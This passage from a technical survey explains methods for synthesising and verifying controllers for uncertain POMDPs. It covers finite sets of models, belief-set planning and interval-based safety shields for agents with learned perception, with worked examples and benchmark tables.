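Uncertainty can also take the form of a finite set of models instead of intervals. For example, an engineer may know that an obstacle stands in one of three places, or that a component is one of several versions. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) study finite sets of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. They call such a set a hidden-model POMDP, and others call it a multi-environment POMDP. Nature picks one model before the run and keeps it, so the uncertainty is static. The set need not be rectangular.

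In one example, an agent crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. The best controller for each place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other places. A controller with two memory nodes that accounts for all three places hits it with probability at most about 2%.

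A finite set of models can also approximate an interval, but the engineer has to choose its members carefully. For the matching bet on a biased coin, the two models p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 give a guarantee of 0.82, but the worst coin in the interval gives only 0.5.

The algorithm, RFPG, follows the same loop. Its first difficulty is finding the worst model, because the sets can have more than 100,000 models and checking each one in every round would take too long. But most models share most of their transition probabilities. For example, an obstacle in one corner doesn't affect a move in the opposite corner. For each state and action, RFPG therefore groups the models that have the same transition probabilities and reward. With the controller fixed, this gives an MDP in which nature is the only player and picks a group at each step.

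As in parameter lifting, nature can mix the behaviour of different models, so the worst case of this MDP is a bound for all of them. The tool PAYNT uses this bound to discard many models at once.

Suppose the sensor's accuracy is one of the 21 values 0.70, 0.71, ..., 0.90, and we again want the lowest probability that the first two readings agree. The model with accuracy 0.70 gives 0.58. A single calculation gives a lower bound of 0.675 for all ten models with accuracies from 0.81 to 0.90, so none of them is the worst.

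RFPG then improves the controller on the worst model by gradient ascent. The softmax function turns adjustable numbers into the controller's action and memory-update probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one, which keeps every probability positive. RFPG computes the exact gradient of the expected reward with respect to these numbers by solving systems of linear equations over the product of states and memory nodes. It takes ten small steps, then looks for the worst model again.

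The steps have momentum, so each one also continues part of the previous movement. RFPG keeps this momentum when the worst model changes, so earlier steps still influence how the controller is updated against the new model. The worst-case value can still fall between rounds, so the algorithm returns the best controller it found. A run may end at a local optimum.

### Ten models out of thousands

To test generalisation, Galesloot and colleagues drew ten models at random from each large set, ran RFPG and its competitors on these ten, and then verified the resulting controllers on the whole set. The competitors were SAYNT, a planner for ordinary POMDPs, and plain gradient ascent. Each solved either the ten models separately or one combined model that starts in one of the ten at random, which rewards good average performance.

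For a grid with five obstacles and about 12,000 possible arrangements, one such draw gave these worst-case rewards:

| Controller | Worst of the ten models | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SAYNT, best of ten single-model controllers | −180 | −284 |
| Gradient ascent on the combined model | −173 | −230 |
| RFPG on the ten models | −149 | −220 |
| RFPG on all models | – | −206 |

The largest set has about 131,000 models of an electronic component that switches between power modes while serving requests. With ten of these models, RFPG reached on average 91% of the worst-case reward it achieved with all of them. The best competitor reached 64%.

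RFPG does not always find the better controller. On a network scheduling problem with 140 models, SAYNT's controller for the combined model was about 7% better, since ten models drawn from only 140 are more likely to include the important ones. On the same problem, RFPG did nearly as well when it picked a random model in each round instead of the worst one. On a problem with 131,000 models, random picks gave much lower values that fluctuated strongly during training.

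### Reinforcement learning and controller extraction

RFPG computes its gradient from linear equations that cover every state, so large models slow it down. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) avoids this step with a method called Lexpop. Lexpop trains a recurrent network on simulated runs using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and needs the full model only to verify the result.

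To limit overfitting, Lexpop stores every worst-case model it finds and trains on all of them. It runs 256 simulations at once. The newest model gets about 60% of these, and each older one gets 40% as many as the next newer one. This only partly prevents forgetting, because a model six rounds older than the newest has a share of less than one simulation.

After each round of training, Lexpop extracts a controller in one of two ways. Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata, arranges recorded runs in a tree and merges branches whose later behaviour is statistically indistinguishable. The other method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the first, using a memory that can hold only one of k values. Feeding this network every combination of memory value and observation then gives the controller. The user chooses the maximum number of nodes with SIG, whereas the size of an Alergia controller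 depends on the data.

Training uses adjusted rewards and a discount factor of 0.995, because learning was unstable without discounting. Verification checks the extracted controller against the original specification, which has no reward adjustments or discounting, so these changes cannot affect the guarantee.

Hudák and colleagues gave Lexpop and RFPG one hour each and repeated every run ten times. The table shows the average worst-case value of the middle half of the runs, using SIG for the extraction. Higher values are better.

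| Problem | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Five obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205.1 | −218.3 |
| Network | about 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | about 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.2 | −163.2 |
| Drone | about 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, enlarged | about 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.4 | −170.5 |
| Moving obstacles | about 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.8 | −86.9 |

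RFPG is better on the two smallest models, where exact gradients take little computation, and Lexpop is much better on the largest. Part of that lead is due to memory. On the drone and moving-obstacle problems, RFPG could not finish a single round until Hudák and colleagues cut its controllers to one node.

Extraction can lose some of what the network has learned. With a single known model, the loss was often small. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, the network succeeded in 61% of simulated runs, and the extracted controllers had a verified success probability of 0.58, compared with 0.40 for SAYNT's controller. With many models, the loss grows because the network's memory has to track both the hidden state and which model it is in. On the enlarged Avoid problem, the loss grew as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues attributed this to the limited memory allowed in extraction, because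 an imitating network without that limit performed as well as the original.

The two-door robot has the same problem on a small scale. A network that waits for a lead of three has to distinguish five situations, so a three-node controller cannot copy it exactly, and the strategy's guarantee of 0.927 would not apply to the controller.

### Exhaustive search over small controllers

None of these methods can prove that no better controller exists. An exhaustive search can prove this for deterministic controllers with a fixed number of nodes and a finite set of models, because there are finitely many candidates. The number of candidates can exceed 10¹⁰⁰, so the search has to reject most of them in large groups.

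*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents SMPMC, a tool that searches for a controller that meets the threshold in every model of the set. It writes this requirement as a logical formula and uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. The solver fixes one choice of the controller at a time, and after each choice a probabilistic model checker tests whether the threshold can still be met.

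In the two-door example, let the threshold be 0.75 and the sensor accuracy 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. A deterministic memoryless controller looks first. For each of the two readings, it then opens the left door, opens the right door or looks again, so there are nine controllers. Suppose the solver first tries opening the right door after a reading of "left". The model checker leaves the choice after "right" open and even lets it depend on the hidden state, which can only make the result too high. With accuracy 0.7, the robot then succeeds with probability 0.3 if the left door is safe and 1 if the right one is. The average of 0.65 is below the threshold, so the solver can reject all three controllers that contain this choice.

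The mirror image, opening the left door after "right", eliminates two more controllers. After each reading, the remaining four either open the indicated door or look again, and they guarantee 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Six checks have shown that none of the nine controllers meets the threshold.

When a complete candidate passes the checks, the solver searches for a model in which the controller fails. If it finds one, it adds a permanent constraint that excludes this controller and perhaps others. The search again alternates between controllers and worst-case models, but it cannot cycle because it never drops a constraint. Given enough time, it either finds a controller or proves that none exists, up to the model checker's numerical precision of 10⁻⁴.

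The solver also accepts constraints on the controller's form. In one problem with full observability, an agent must collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are, and it slips to the left of its direction of travel 10% of the time. SMPMC proved that no decision tree with one or three nodes succeeds for every placement, then found a five-node tree that does. The tree uses the slipping to move the agent in a spiral that eventually covers the whole grid.

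SMPMC and a version of PAYNT that Heck and colleagues extended for the purpose were each run on 82 problems that require a single robust controller without such constraints. With a limit of half an hour per problem, each tool solved 43, including 16 that the other did not.

### What the verified worst case proves

The table sets the four methods beside sequential convex programming.

| Method | Uncertainty | Memory | Guarantee | Largest reported model |
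|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential convex programming | Intervals and other polytopes | Size chosen in advance | Bound on the worst case, sometimes pessimistic for static uncertainty | 476,009 states |
| rFSCNet | Intervals | Learned, up to a chosen size | Same | 13,552 states |
| RFPG | Finite set of models | Size estimated from sample models, at most four nodes | Exact worst case over the set | About 131,000 models with up to 737 states |
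| Lexpop | Finite set of models | Extracted from a network | Exact worst case over the set | About 262,000 states, 400 models |
| SMPMC | Finite set of models | Fixed size, deterministic | Meets the threshold in every model, or proof that no such controller does | More than 20,000 states in robust problems |

The verified value applies to one controller, so the best possible guarantee is at least this good, however that controller was found. Choosing the best of 20 training runs is therefore legitimate. If the values were estimated by simulation, the best of the 20 would probably be partly due to luck, but here each value is calculated over all admissible models.

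The proof covers only the models in the set. RFPG's controller trained on ten obstacle arrangements is guaranteed a value of at least −149 on those ten, but its value can fall to −220 on the others.

How tightly a controller's distance from the optimum can be bounded depends on the problem. In the Avoid grid, the best rFSCNet controller has a worst-case cost of 18.16, and even an agent that saw the state could not guarantee less than 18.05, so no controller can improve on it by more than 0.6%. For Intercept, the corresponding costs are 34.95 and 16.99, so the controller may be nearly optimal or may have about twice the optimal cost. The experiments with RFPG and Lexpop compare controllers only with one another, so they give no such bound.

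A negative answer from SMPMC shows only that no deterministic controller of the size it searched meets the specification. Even if it proved that no deterministic three-node controller opens the safe door with probability 0.9 under the worst sensor, the randomised three-node controller would still guarantee 0.915.

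## Planning with sets of beliefs

Finite-state controllers need a limit on their memory. Planners for ordinary POMDPs can avoid this limit by using the belief, which summarises a history of any length. However, updating the belief with Bayes' rule requires the transition and observation probabilities, and in an uncertain POMDP these differ between admissible models. One history therefore leads to a set of beliefs.

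### One history, many beliefs

The two-door example is easiest to work out with odds, meaning the belief in the left door divided by the belief in the right one. The odds start at 1. A reading of "left" multiplies them by q_L/(1 − q_R), and a reading of "right" multiplies them by (1 − q_L)/q_R. After one "left" reading they lie between 0.7/0.3 and 0.9/0.1, which corresponds to the familiar range of beliefs from 0.7 to 0.9.

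If the next reading is "right", the result depends on what may vary:

- If both doors share one fixed accuracy, the two factors cancel and the belief is exactly 0.5.
- If each door has its own fixed accuracy, the odds are q_L(1 − q_L) / (q_R(1 − q_R)). The product q(1 − q) is 0.21 at accuracy 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.9, so the odds lie between 3/7 and 7/3, and the belief lies in [0.3, 0.7].
- If the accuracy may change at each look, the odds can be as low as (0.7 · 0.1)/(0.3 · 0.9) = 7/27 or as high as 27/7. The belief then lies in about [0.21, 0.79].

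| Readings | One fixed accuracy | Fixed accuracy for each door | Accuracy may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | [0.70, 0.90] | [0.70, 0.90] | [0.70, 0.90] |
| left, right | 0.50 | [0.30, 0.70] | [0.21, 0.79] |
| left, right, left | [0.70, 0.90] | [0.56, 0.94] | [0.38, 0.97] |
| left, right, left, right | 0.50 | [0.16, 0.84] | [0.06, 0.94] |

A planner that stores only the interval of beliefs and updates it after each reading computes the intervals in the last column, because it does not record which accuracy produced which belief. For a fixed sensor, these intervals are valid but too wide. Computing the exact set requires storing each belief with the model that produced it.

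Judging every action by the worst belief in the current set can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the robot may look at most three times, the accuracy may change between looks, and the readings are "left", "right", "left". The belief in the left door may be as low as 0.38, so a robot that plans for the worst belief does better by tossing a coin, which succeeds half the time. If it tosses a coin whenever the first two readings disagree, it gains nothing from the third look, and the guarantee falls from 0.784 to 0.7.

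The sensor that makes "left, right, left" so misleading has accuracy 0.7 at the first look, 0.9 at the second and 0.7 at the third. With this sensor, majority voting succeeds with probability 0.868. Nature can't choose the worst accuracies for every history at once, so the planner has to consider the worst case from the start of the run.

### Robust value iteration on beliefs

Osogami does this by computing nature's worst choice together with the agent's best action. Let Vₙ(b) be the best reward the agent can guarantee from step n onwards with belief b. Then

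Vₙ(b) = maxₐ min_p Σₛ b(s) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(t, z | s) · Vₙ₊₁(b′)].

The inner sum is over next states t and observations z. Their joint probability is p(t, z | s), and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives under p. Nature chooses p from a convex set, separately for each state and action. It chooses again at every step, after seeing the agent's action, so the uncertainty is dynamic and the result may be pessimistic for a sensor whose probabilities don't change over time.

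When the probabilities are known, planners represent the value function by α-vectors. Each α-vector lists one plan's value for each hidden state in which the run might start. The plan's value at belief b is the average of these numbers weighted by b, which is linear in b. The best value over all plans is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex in b.

Nature's minimization may break this structure, since a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. Osogami's proof treats each step as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks an α-vector for every possible observation and nature picks p. The payoff is linear in each choice, so a minimax theorem allows the order of the choices to be reversed if both sets of choices are convex. The agent's set becomes convex once it may mix vectors. When the agent chooses first, nature can find the worst p for each hidden state separately, whatever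 the belief. Each combination of vectors then gives one number per state again, so the value function is convex.

For the two doors, the vectors list the success probability if the left door is safe and if the right one is:

- Opening the left door gives (1, 0), and opening the right door gives (0, 1).
- Looking once and opening the indicated door gives (0.7, 0.7), because nature picks accuracy 0.7 in both states.
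- Looking, then opening the left door after "left" and looking once more after "right", gives 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.91 and 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49. The mirror image gives (0.49, 0.91).
- Looking and then following (0.91, 0.49) after "left" and (0.49, 0.91) after "right" gives 0.7 · 0.91 + 0.3 · 0.49 = 0.784 in both states.

The last plan is majority voting, which the method finds without a limit on memory nodes.

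The equation is correct only if the uncertainty set is convex. Suppose the sensor shows "left" or "right" with equal probability when the right door is safe. When the left door is safe, it either always shows "left" or always shows "right". The equation lets nature pick one of these two sensors but then updates the belief as if the agent knew which, so it gives one look a value of 0.75. An agent that doesn't know can guarantee only 0.5. If the set also contains every mixture of the two sensors, nature makes the reading a coin toss whichever door is safe, and the equation gives 0.5.

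The exact method may need infinitely many vectors, because the robust value function may not consist of finitely many flat pieces. Keeping a finite number of valid vectors gives a lower bound. For discounted rewards, each round shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so the values converge.

Osogami's point-based version keeps one vector for each belief in a chosen finite set. For a given belief b and action, it finds the worst-case probabilities p by minimising Σ_z U(z), where U(z) must be at least Σ_{s,t} b(s) · p(t, z | s) · α(t) for every stored vector α. This is a linear programme when the allowed p form a polytope, as they do with interval bounds.

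The printed procedure then builds the new vector from one best stored vector per observation, which can overstate the guarantee when several stored vectors are equally good. For example, a machine drops a ball through slot 1 or slot 2, and an agent who cannot see the ball has to name the cup it landed in. From slot 2 the ball always lands in cup X. From slot 1 it lands in X with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise in Y. If the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the ball went through slot 1, the worst case for the agent is a 0.375 probability of landing in X from that slot, which makes the two cups equally likely.

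If the procedure uses only the vector for naming X, the new vector is (0.375, 1) for slots 1 and 2. At a belief of 0.6 in slot 1, this vector gives a value of 0.625, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 there. Weighting the tied vectors by the multipliers of the linear programme, here one half each, gives (0.5, 0.5), which is valid at every belief.

These ties also matter when the agent acts. In Osogami's robust belief update, the agent solves the linear programme for its current belief and applies Bayes' rule with nature's worst p. The two-door robot thus uses accuracy 0.7 every time and ends with a belief of 0.5 after "left, right". In the ball example, the actions are tied at the updated belief, and an agent that breaks the tie by always naming X wins with probability only 0.28 if the true probability is 0.1. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to carry out the mixed plan that the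 vector represents instead of taking any action that looks best at the updated belief.

Osogami tested the point-based backup inside heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on the value function and explores beliefs where the bounds are far apart. The optimal value under any admissible model is a valid initial upper bound, because the worst-case value cannot exceed it. The initial lower bound comes from the worst-case value of repeating a single action. On the Heaven and Hell problem, the search found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

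### Averages, optimism and partly known distributions

Other work keeps the belief but replaces the pure worst-case objective. *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers several credible models and seeks the single policy with the highest expected reward over all of them. The agent learns from the system's outputs which model is likely to be true, in effect keeping one belief over pairs of hidden state and model. If the two-door sensor has accuracy 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, three readings of "left" and three of "right" raise the probability of accuracy 0.7 from 0.33 to 0.66.

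Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, allows ambiguity about the correct transition model and ranks policies by a weighted average of their worst and best cases. With weight 0.6 on the worst case, one look at the doors is worth 0.6 · 0.7 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.78. The weight expresses the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity, so this value is not a guarantee. Nature is also no longer purely an opponent, and the 2024 paper by Bovy and colleagues notes that Saghafian relates the model to nonzero-sum games.

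In a third variant, nature chooses a distribution over probabilities. In *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity*, Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2019) bound the moments of this distribution, such as its mean, and maximise the expected reward under the worst distribution that fits those bounds. If the engineer knows only that the sensor's average accuracy lies between 0.78 and 0.82, one look succeeds with probability at least 0.78.

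The method assumes that the agent can observe nature's earlier choices, so the agent can update a single belief with the correct probabilities and needs no belief set. The robot would have to learn after each look how accurate its sensor had just been. That is plausible in some applications, such as an epidemic whose past infection rates become known later, but not for a sensor that nobody rechecks.

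### Finitely many candidate models

If experts disagree, the uncertainty may consist of a few complete models instead of intervals. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies such sets. This setting generalizes hidden-model POMDPs because the observation probabilities may also differ between models. Nature's choice is again static.

Methods for rectangular sets fit this problem badly because they let nature combine one expert's probabilities in one state with another's in the next. The rewards also need a common scale, because if one expert uses much larger numbers than the others, the worst case may depend mostly on the units.

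To express nature's choice as an initial belief, Bovy and colleagues add the model's index i to the hidden state. A pair (s, i) moves according to model i, and the index never changes. All the probabilities in this larger POMDP are known exactly except the initial probabilities of the indices. Bovy and colleagues call a POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs an adversarial-belief POMDP. It is a special case of a partially observable stochastic game in which nature moves only once, at the beginning.

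They also prove that the general problem reduces to narrower ones with the same optimal policies. If nature chooses the starting state, an extra first step whose transition differs between models can reproduce that choice, so a set of models that differ only in their transitions is enough. The reduction increases the model's size only polynomially.

Another reduction moves the differences between models into the observations and rewards. The new state holds one copy of the hidden state for each model, and all the copies move at every step. The chosen model only determines which copy produces the observation and the reward. With |S| states and n models, the new POMDP has |S|ⁿ states, so three states and five models give 243 states.

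The reward functions also have to differ between models. Suppose there is one state, one observation and two actions, and the models differ in which action earns +1 and which earns −1. Any deterministic policy earns −1 in one of the models, so the robust policy tosses a coin. If the models shared a reward function, this would be an ordinary POMDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy.

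### Solving for the worst initial belief

Since the enlarged POMDP is exact, ordinary value iteration can compute its α-vectors without minimising over p. A linear programme then finds the initial belief at which the best vector has the lowest value, and its dual finds the probabilities with which the agent should choose among the plans. These are the solutions to a matrix game in which the agent chooses a plan and an adversary chooses the starting state.

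There are two possible models of the doors. In one, the left door is always safe and the sensor has accuracy 0.7. In the other, the right door is always safe and the accuracy is 0.9. If the robot may look once, the useful plans are opening left, (1, 0), opening right, (0, 1), and opening the indicated door, (0.7, 0.9). Each pair gives the plan's probability of success in the two models. The worst-case belief assigns probability 0.75 to the left model. The robot's best strategy is to open the left door at once with probability 1/6 and look first with probability 5/6, which guarantees a success probability of 0.75 in both models. Always looking first guarantees only 0.7.

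A random choice of plan at the start can also be turned into a policy that randomises at each step, with the same value. This method is exact for a finite horizon, but each step can turn |Γ| vectors into up to |A| · |Γ|^|Z| new ones, so Bovy and colleagues also adapt HSVI to discounted rewards. Before each search, their version, AB-HSVI, finds the initial belief with the smallest current lower bound and searches from there. It stops when the upper and lower bounds at that belief are within a tolerance ε of each other. The optimal worst-case value is at most that upper bound, so the guaranteed value is within ε of the optimum.

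The benchmarks are new because none existed. In the Bird problem, a manager protects an endangered species and may pay to control feral cats. One expert thinks that a low population stays low with probability 0.6 despite cat control, another says 0.2, and a third disagrees about how reliably the manager can tell a middling population from a low one. The test versions have randomly generated probabilities, two observations, and three to five each of states, actions and experts. Each of the seven problem sizes had a one-hour time limit.

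| What the experts disagree about | Sizes solved, of seven | Time for the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions only | 2 | 59 s |
| Observations only | 5 | 85 s |
| Both | 1 | 2,039 s |

These problems are not translations of one another, but they suggest uncertain observations are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. A model's size is a weak predictor of its difficulty. Of 100 random instances with three states, three actions, three experts and uncertain transitions, only 35 took longer than 30 seconds.

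The other benchmark extends RockSample. With two rocks near the start, one of them good, AB-HSVI solved a 7 × 7 grid with 99 states in 1,281 seconds. It did not finish with three rocks, and with two rocks far from the start it failed on a 5 × 5 grid. On a 3 × 3 grid with two rocks, computing the robust policy took about twice as long as computing separate policies for all the models. It took 18 times as long with three rocks and 65 times as long with four. The robust policy's reward was close to what the separate policies earned in their own models, and far above the worst case of a policy that assumes the wrong model.

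### Beliefs or finite-state controllers

Belief planners search over policies of any size and can give both lower and upper bounds on the best value a policy can guarantee. After an hour, a planner had not solved one Bird instance with four states, but it had found a policy with a guaranteed value of 63.91 and proved that no policy can guarantee more than 83.48. If sequential convex programming or policy gradients stop early, they give only the value of the controller they have found.

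AB-HSVI does not scale as well as sequential convex programming. Its benchmarks have at most 99 states and five models, while sequential convex programming has produced controllers for an aircraft model with 476,009 states. The experiments pose different problems, so this is not a direct comparison, but the sizes differ by several orders of magnitude. A controller is also easier to run because it looks up its next action in a table, whereas the robust belief update requires solving a linear programme after each observation.

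Proving a guarantee without a time limit is harder with beliefs than with a fixed controller, which has finitely many nodes and therefore a finite product with the model. If the two-door robot's accuracy may change, each further "left, right" pair widens its belief set, from [0.21, 0.79] to [0.06, 0.94] and so on, so there are infinitely many sets to check. A runtime monitor can keep an enclosure of the current set, but that alone proves nothing about the whole run.

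Without discounting, choosing actions by the value function can also fail. If the two-door robot can look as many times as it likes, its value is one at every belief, although no policy attains it. Opening a door always has a lower value, so a planner that picks the action with the highest value looks forever and never succeeds. HSVI avoids this by discounting, but the resulting policy may differ from the one the engineer asked for.

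The two approaches can work together. Each α-vector has an action and, for every observation, a vector to follow next. Storing these links turns the vectors into the memory nodes of a finite-state controller, and Bovy and colleagues prove that running the controller from a vector's node achieves at least that vector's value. Robust value iteration can then check the controller against intervals or an undiscounted threshold, even though the planner used neither. The controller may have as many nodes as there are vectors, but verification handles large products of model and controller much more easily than synthesis does.

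## Interval models and runtime shields for agents with learned perception

When a neural network does the sensing, engineers have to measure its error rates because they can't work them out from its design. They run the network on images whose true state they know, count its answers, and turn the counts into intervals for the error rates. A POMDP with these intervals is an uncertain POMDP, which engineers can use to verify a controller before deployment. They can also use it in a shield, a component that runs alongside the controller and blocks actions it cannot show to be safe enough.

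### From a confusion matrix to an observation function

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image it estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. Counting how often each true class received each estimate gives a confusion matrix. The one for heading looks like this:

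| True heading | Images | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages in each row are the observation probabilities O(s, z) for one true state. The model uses only these nine numbers for the heading and 25 for the distance, and doesn't include the camera, the lighting or the network's parameters.

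Păsăreanu and colleagues added a simple model of the plane's movement and the controller. Together they form a Markov chain, and the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the plane strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees. A plane that starts on the line and heading straight steers straight with a probability of only 0.61, because the network often misjudges the heading. It turns right by mistake with probability 0.27, and then turns right again with probability 0.037, so about 1% of runs pass the heading limit this way in the first two moves. PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds to check 30 steps.

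They also tested a run-time guard, a rule extracted from the network that flags images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on these the accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model treats the images as independent, so in the model the probability of ten rejections is only 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But fog that spoils one image will usually spoil the next too, so the real probability may be far higher.

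### What a hundred images can prove

The frequencies in a confusion matrix are estimates, which can be inaccurate when the sample is small. Suppose the network classifies 100 images of one state without an error. If its true error rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3%. We can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%.

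A model has many such entries, and the guarantee holds only if every entry's interval contains the true value. The union bound adds up the probabilities that the intervals miss. With 20 entries and a total allowed miss probability of 5%, each interval may miss with probability 0.25%, and the upper bound on the error rate becomes 5.8%. Doubling the number of images would bring it back to 3%. The upper bound grows slowly with the number of entries, reaching 8.2% for 256 entries and 100 images per state.

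*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds its intervals this way, using Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain the true probability at least as often as promised for every sample size. These intervals split the permitted error between their lower and upper ends, which raises the two figures for 100 images from 3.0% to 3.6% and from 5.8% to 6.5%.

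In the two-door robot example, whether the confidence level applies to each interval or to both together can decide which controller passes. Suppose a technician tests the sensor 64 times with each door safe, and 51 of the 64 readings are correct for each door. A reading is either correct or wrong, so one interval per door is enough. At 95% confidence, each interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.89. Majority voting needs an accuracy of at least 0.674, so it passes. For both intervals to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 97.5%, and the lower end drops to 0.66. Majority voting then guarantees only 0.73, below the 0.75 threshold, while waiting for a lead of two still guarantees 0.79.

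Data are often scarcest for the states that matter most. Only 398 TaxiNet images show the plane far to the left of the centre line, compared with 4,084 that show it near the centre. The network classified 101 of the 398 correctly and misclassified 152 as showing the plane on the centre line. The interval for the probability of a correct classification in this state is about 21% to 30%.

The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues ignored transitions that never occurred in the data when they computed confidence intervals for the whole system, and their calculation did not get beyond four steps in two hours. A Clopper–Pearson interval for a zero count runs from zero to a positive number, and the synthesis methods based on convex optimisation do not allow such intervals.

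### Shields that use only what is possible

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that needs no error rates. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of states that are possible given the actions and observations so far. Updating this set requires knowing only which transitions and observations have positive probability. Before the run, a solver computes the winning supports, from which some policy reaches the target with probability one and never enters a bad state. During the run, the shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is winning.

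Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, so one shield works for every POMDP with the same possible transitions and observations. That includes every instantiation of a graph-preserving interval model. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the shield stays valid even when the model includes transitions that never occur.

Carr and colleagues combined the shield with reinforcement learning on six grid problems, one of which has 4,232 states. On average, 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation without the shield, and none did with it. Switching the shield off suddenly partway through training led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out gradually led to 27. The shield doesn't steer the agent towards its goal, though. In one problem, an agent choosing at random among the allowed actions reached the goal in 8% of episodes, compared with 1% without the shield.

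This shield is useless in the example with two doors. Any reading can be wrong, so the robot can never rule out either door, and the shield would block both forever. Intervals estimated from data cause the same problem, because an error that never occurred in the sample still has a positive upper bound. A shield for such a sensor has to allow a small risk, so it needs probabilities.

### A shield that tests the worst belief

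Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly and that only the observation probabilities are given as intervals. Their shield builds on a simpler one for an agent that can see the state. An engineer chooses a set C of safe states in which the agent can remain with high probability. In each state s, the simpler shield allows the set Ω(s) of actions that lead to C with probability at least γ.

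The agent can't see s, so Scarbro and Mangal give each action a a score at belief b:

φₐ(b) = total belief in the states s for which a is in Ω(s).

The score is the probability that the simple shield would have allowed the action. The shield for the uncertain model allows the action only if the action's score is at least β at every belief consistent with the history. Since this set of beliefs is hard to compute exactly, the shield uses a larger set that is easier to describe, called the belief envelope.

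In the two-door example with accuracies in [0.7, 0.9] and β = 0.75, looking is always allowed. After one "left" reading, the belief in the left door may be as low as 0.7, so the shield blocks opening it. After two "left" readings, the lowest belief is 0.845 and the shield allows opening the door. After "left, right", the lowest belief is 0.21, and it takes three more "left" readings in a row to raise it to 0.767, above β.

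As in planning, judging every action by the worst belief can be too conservative. If the accuracy really is 0.7, wrong readings are frequent enough that, with positive probability, the robot keeps looking forever without collecting the evidence it needs. By contrast, the controller that waits for a lead of two guarantees a success probability of 0.845.

### Updating the envelope by linear programming

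After an action a and an observation z, the shield computes a new envelope from the old one. For a single belief b, the Bayes update computes the predicted probabilities y(t) = Σₛ P(s, a, t) · b(s), forms the products u(t) = w(t) · y(t), and divides them by their sum. The weight w(t) may be any value in the interval for O(t, z).

The first step is linear. The second multiplies two unknowns, the belief and the error rate. Scarbro and Mangal replace each product with four linear inequalities, a standard relaxation due to McCormick. They describe the result as an over-approximation, but it is exact. The inequalities imply w⁻(t) · y(t) ≤ u(t) ≤ w⁺(t) · y(t), where w⁻(t) and w⁺(t) are the ends of the interval for w(t), and every u(t) in that range is the product of y(t) and some admissible w(t). These two inequalities alone would give the same answer with less computation.

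The third step divides by an unknown total, which makes the problem nonlinear. The Charnes-Cooper transformation makes it linear again by multiplying all variables by a common factor that fixes the total at a constant.

Each linear programme then finds the lowest or highest possible belief in one state. The new envelope is the set of beliefs that satisfy these bounds and sum to one. A model with 16 states needs 32 of these linear programmes, plus another 32 to find the ranges of y that the McCormick inequalities use.

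In the paper's example, the belief in the first of two states lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of the observation lies in [0.7, 0.9] in the first state and in [0.2, 0.4] in the second. After the observation, the lower bound on the belief in the first state is 0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.538, and the upper bound is 0.871. An action that is safe only in the first state passes the test for β = 0.5 but not for β = 0.6.

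With two states the box is exact, but with more it can contain beliefs that no admissible model produces. Suppose there are four states and only two possible beliefs, one split equally between states 1 and 3 and the other between states 2 and 4. An action that is safe only in states 1 and 2 has a score of 0.5 under both beliefs. The box allows any belief that assigns each state a probability of at most 0.5, including one split equally between states 3 and 4, where the score is zero.

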